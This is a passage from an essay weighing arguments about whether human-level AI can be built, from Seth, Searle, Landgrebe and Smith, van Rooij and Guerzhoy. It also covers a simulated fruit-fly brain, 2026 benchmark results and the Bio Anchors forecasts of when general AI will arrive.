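In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues against the idea of replacing neurons one at a time, which Sutskever proposed in 2022. A computer's software is separate from its hardware, but Seth argues that what a brain cell does can't be separated from what it is made of. For instance, some neurons apparently fire to clear waste left by their own metabolism. Seth concludes that nobody could make a perfect silicon substitute, because it would need a metabolism. This is a serious objection to perfect replacement, but an imperfect substitute might be enough for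 intelligence. It would have to send signals that the other neurons could use, and it could copy the timing of the waste-clearing signals, if they matter, without producing waste.

A computer may be able to do the job of something that is not a computer. One of Seth's own examples, which he takes from the cognitive scientist Tim van Gelder, is a steam engine's governor. Its two heavy balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up and close a valve, which slows the engine down without any calculation. Seth says that a computer doing the same job would be hopelessly inefficient and would misrepresent how the governor works. But it would still control the engine, and electronic controllers now regulate the speed of most cars. If the brain is like the governor, step 2 is false as Sutskever stated it. He could then argue instead that a digital computer can simulate the brain's behaviour closely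 enough, whether or not the brain is computing.

Chirimuuta's argument makes that substitute harder to rely on, because if every model of the brain leaves most of it out, researchers need some reason to think they have kept the parts that matter. The philosophers Landgrebe and Smith go further and claim that nobody can obtain an adequate model.

In a July 2025 opinion piece for the *Los Angeles Times*, which The Star also ran as *The human brain doesn't learn, think or recall like an AI*, a cognitive neuroscience researcher calls Sutskever and Jensen Huang, the founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, "dangerously wrong". The writer objects mainly to what comparing brains to AI does to people. For example, a piano-teaching app might rate a child who plays perfectly and hates it above one who makes mistakes and loves it, though the second child is more likely to be playing ten years later. The writer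 also says that great discoveries came from breaking patterns, as when Alexander Fleming noticed mould killing bacteria in a dish he had accidentally left out.

That is hardly an argument about what machines can do, though it may be good advice for schools. The writer says that AI learns and understands in fundamentally different ways from people, but not which tasks this would prevent it from doing. A machine could work differently from a brain and still pass the same exam. The remark about patterns comes closest to setting a limit on AI, but one lucky accident in a laboratory isn't enough to establish that limit.

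### Simulation and experience

Searle argued in 1980 that running a program could never be enough to give a machine a mind. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but has a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows rules for handling symbols, would not understand Chinese either.

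Searle distinguished simulating something from producing it. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, quote his remark that nobody supposes a simulated rainstorm "will leave us all drenched". Searle accepted that a nonliving machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he held that a program alone would not provide them. Bishop and Nasuto add that whether a physical system counts as computing depends partly on how an observer chooses to describe its states, whereas consciousness doesn't depend on anyone's description.

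All of this could be true without affecting Sutskever's prediction. Searle's argument requires the man in the room to give excellent answers, because otherwise nobody would be tempted to think he understood Chinese. The rainstorm comparison also fails when the product is information. A simulated storm leaves the carpet dry, but a simulated calculator gives real sums, and a chess program's moves count in a real game. Seth agrees with Searle about consciousness but distinguishes it from intelligence. He describes intelligence as mainly about doing things and consciousness as mainly about being, and says that AI systems can reasonably be credited with some form of intelligence.

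Searle's distinction would matter to performance if consciousness affected behavior in a way that computation couldn't reproduce. Bishop and Nasuto, citing Penrose among others, allow that consciousness might have causal power of its own. In that case, an unconscious copy of a brain would eventually behave differently from the original. Something in the living brain, such as whether a neuron fires, would then have to differ from what the best possible simulation predicted. That claim about physics needs the same kind of evidence as Penrose's non-computable collapses.

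### A simulated fly brain

Researchers have begun to test how much biological detail a computer model of a brain can leave out. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a model of the whole central brain of an adult fruit fly, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The model is based on a map of the fly's wiring and information about which chemical signals its neurons use. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. If no more signals arrive, the total gradually decays. The model leaves out microtubules, electric fields and metabolism.

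The researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing and water-sensing neurons to see which others responded. The model accurately predicted neurons that respond to tastes and that a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, and the researchers checked this in living flies by switching neurons on with light. When they stimulated the model's touch-sensing neurons, it activated a small group of cells already known to control how a fly grooms its antennae.

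These results count against the idea that a simulation must copy everything in a neuron to be useful. The model left out the microtubules and metabolism of fly neurons and still made good predictions. But feeding and grooming are simple compared with algebra, and a model can predict which cells respond without being able to do everything the fly does. A human brain has nearly 700,000 times as many neurons, and nobody has fully mapped its wiring yet.

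## Whether what is possible will be built

Step 5 of the argument is that people will find a suitable program and run it at a bearable cost. Turing admitted in 1951 that nobody knew how to write one. Some critics accept that the brain is an ordinary physical system, or even that thinking is computation, but deny that anyone can build a machine to match the brain.

### Landgrebe and Smith on unobtainable models

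Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have argued since 2022 that general AI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the case and answer their opponents in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that a computer can only run algorithms, that an algorithm implements a mathematical model, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a human brain, so a faster computer would not help. They are strict materialists and do not say that the brain does anything uncomputable.

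This lets them set aside Deutsch's principle without refuting it. Even if a universal computer can simulate any physical system, someone must supply the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that means describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and nobody can measure all of that.

Engineers might avoid the problem by training a network on examples of what people do. Landgrebe and Smith reply that human behaviour is non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if one case followed for a long time gives the same average as many cases observed at once. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls a thousand times gets about the same average as a thousand people who roll once each.

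Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so expected wealth grows 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their original wealth, a loss of about 5% a round. If four players start with $100 each and get the four possible results of two tosses, they end with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average wealth has risen to $110.25, but three of the four have lost money.

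| Rounds | Average wealth | Wealth after equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | about $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average. That average is therefore a badly misleading guide for someone about to play.

Machine learning depends on a similar kind of inference. A network that does well on its training examples will do well on new cases only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that depend on what has already happened. If they are right, a system could pass every test and still fail soon afterwards.

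The gamble is an awkward example for Landgrebe and Smith, because a few lines of arithmetic model it exactly. They concede that it does not carry over to real complex systems, so non-ergodicity alone can't be what makes a brain impossible to model. They also say that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and call this ability intelligence. But a brain also has only its own past and its ancestors' past to learn from. If that was enough for brains, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why no machine could do the same.

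William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, had answered their book three years earlier in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system does something, from simulation, which only has to get the same results. General AI needs only simulation. People differ widely in intelligence, and a machine only has to come within the human range, so it need not copy any particular brain. Chess programs, for example, beat every human champion without modeling any champion's brain.

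Rapaport also points out that "we have no method" does not imply "there can be no method". Landgrebe and Smith compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine but offer no mathematical proof that general AI is impossible. In the book they relied partly on the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who had ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. In the 2026 paper they say they do not think the human mind can create such mathematics. That is a forecast about mathematicians, and it needs evidence just as Sutskever's forecast does.

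Still, Landgrebe and Smith's argument weakens one defence of step 5. Chalmers suggested that people could copy a brain without understanding it, but they would still have to find out which details to copy and then measure them. Landgrebe and Smith give good reasons to think this will be very hard. They have much less to say against a machine that reaches the same abilities by another route.

### A proof that learning is intractable

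In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, and so that a suitable program exists. But they claim to prove that nobody can find it by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her program only has to pick human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. If five of 100 possible behaviours are human-like in a given situation, that means slightly more than 5% of the time.

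Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this is intractable, meaning the time required grows out of all proportion as situations become more complex. One hundred binary digits can describe about 10³⁰ different situations, so she could never list the right answer for each.

The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows that either some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is intractable. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. She could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and if it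 did not, the second would be. Her method would therefore let her solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so it cannot exist.

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto found the gap in the proof, which he describes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Dr. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it arbitrary strings and labels and assumes it will still work. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy says the proof therefore shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

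Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out too much. If "image recognition in ImageNet" replaces "AGI", the same mathematics implies that no computer can feasibly learn to sort the photographs in the ImageNet collection, but AlexNet learned to do so in 2012. It succeeded partly because its design had an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards certain patterns, that suited natural images. Nobody knows whether there is an equally good bias for general intelligence, and he does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible.

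His objection seems decisive against the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that nobody can call general AI inevitable without a method that is sure to find it. Sutskever has no such method, but people rarely have one for any invention, and a forecast can be reasonable without it.

The journal that published the proof has since accepted Guerzhoy's reply, while van Rooij and Guest were still calling AI systems "decoys" in 2026. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could feasibly produce beings that use language, then the appearance of humans was either a freak event or evidence that P = NP. If P = NP, every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. It is simpler to suppose that producing such beings is feasible.

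Evolution produced the brain without foresight, which strengthens the brain's role as an existence proof. However, evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and a search can be mathematically tractable yet cost more than any company could pay. The possibility that intelligence evolved through a freak event is also harder to dismiss than it seems, because only planets where that event happened would have anyone to consider the question.

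### What Sutskever thinks is missing

Sutskever does not think that present methods are enough. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025, he says that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and says that the models resemble the first.

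Evolution may have made some skills easy for people to learn. Sutskever thinks this could explain why a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, since sight and movement are ancient abilities. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain for them. He infers that people have a better general way of learning than current AI models, and calls this "a proof that it can be done".

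He mentions one possible obstacle, which he had also raised with Greenberg in 2022. Neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case a machine that learns as well as a person could be far more expensive than today's machines.

When Patel asked how to build such a machine, Sutskever said that he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". Critics fairly complained that he spent much of the interview on what powerful AI would do to the world and never explained how anyone would make it. A company may have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but outsiders can't count a secret idea as evidence. He also said that researchers don't know how to build the systems he was describing, and that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out". So in 2025 his support for step 5 was the human example and his confidence in research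 that nobody else could inspect.

### The record in late 2026

A year later, the current approach had not petered out. In March 2026 ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. People could solve all of the environments, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

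Test scores can mislead, and Landgrebe and Smith give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults that OpenAI gave up in February 2026. OpenAI's staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce the reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad test does not show that an ability is missing, but they predict that machines will fail fresh, well-guarded tests of anything absent from their training material.

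A result in mathematics already challenges the view that AI systems can only repeat their training data. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much less of its input a quantum computer can read than an ordinary computer. The startup Physical Superintelligence built the system around an unreleased Anthropic model, and it found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof could not have been in the training data, because nobody had proved the conjecture before.

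Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has explicit rules, while their concern is open-ended situations. Results from the research group Epoch AI give that answer some support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the group tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. Graded against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the important findings.

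Sutskever's complaint about generalisation fits this contrast. A system can try many approaches to a proof and keep whatever works because a computer can check proofs automatically, but there is no such check for whether a report emphasises the right thing. Still, scores of 65% and 82% would be surprising if machines couldn't do open-ended work at all. The year's results make step 5 more plausible than it was when Sutskever spoke in Toronto, but they don't show that the remaining gap will close.

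Informed people still disagree widely about when general AI might be built. Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, and progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. They are forecasting slightly different things, but their dates are about a decade apart, and they disagree mainly about timing.

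### The brain as a clock

Several forecasters have used the brain to estimate when general AI will be built. The best-known attempt is a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, usually called Bio Anchors. She used several biological comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train a general AI. One was the computing capacity of a human brain, and another was all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. She then estimated how fast the available computation was growing and when it would reach the required amount. Her central forecast was the 2050s.

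Six years later, most forecasts had moved to between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examined what had gone wrong with Cotra's. She had been nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but she had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when they actually made it about 200% more efficient. Together with some smaller errors, this meant that effective computation (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. At that rate, a trillionfold increase takes less than 12 years instead of about 22.

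Cotra based her figure mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation required to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She used a lower rate because she expected progress on general AI to be slower than on a narrow, well-defined task. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her largest error was therefore about the speed of human research, and facts about the brain could not have corrected it.

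Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole method of forecasting general AI from the brain's computation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that nobody would expect general AI to arrive as soon as computers could draw as much power as the brain, which uses 20 watts. Brains and machines also use computation differently, so the amount one needs may be a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected researchers to find a new approach before the 2050s if the current one took that long.

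Astral Codex Ten gives him partial credit, because he was right to expect shorter timelines, although no new approach had replaced deep learning (the training of large neural networks) by early 2026. The blog defends Cotra's framework because correcting the growth figures in a later version of the model moves its forecast to 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computation general AI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Neither side can settle that point until somebody builds a general AI and can compare the estimate with the real amount. The corrected model's agreement with current opinion doesn't settle it either, since both may be wrong in the same way.

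Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, defended a looser comparison in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He rejected the common argument that general AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. All of this was once true of birds, he argued, yet inventors built aeroplanes without copying feathers or muscles once they had engines powerful enough for their weight. Engineers might similarly make up for a poor understanding of the brain with more computing power. This is a good reply to people who expect the brain's complexity to delay general AI, but it doesn't show when general AI will arrive. Nobody can yet do a calculation for general intelligence equivalent to the Wright brothers' calculation of whether an engine of a given power and weight would lift their machine.
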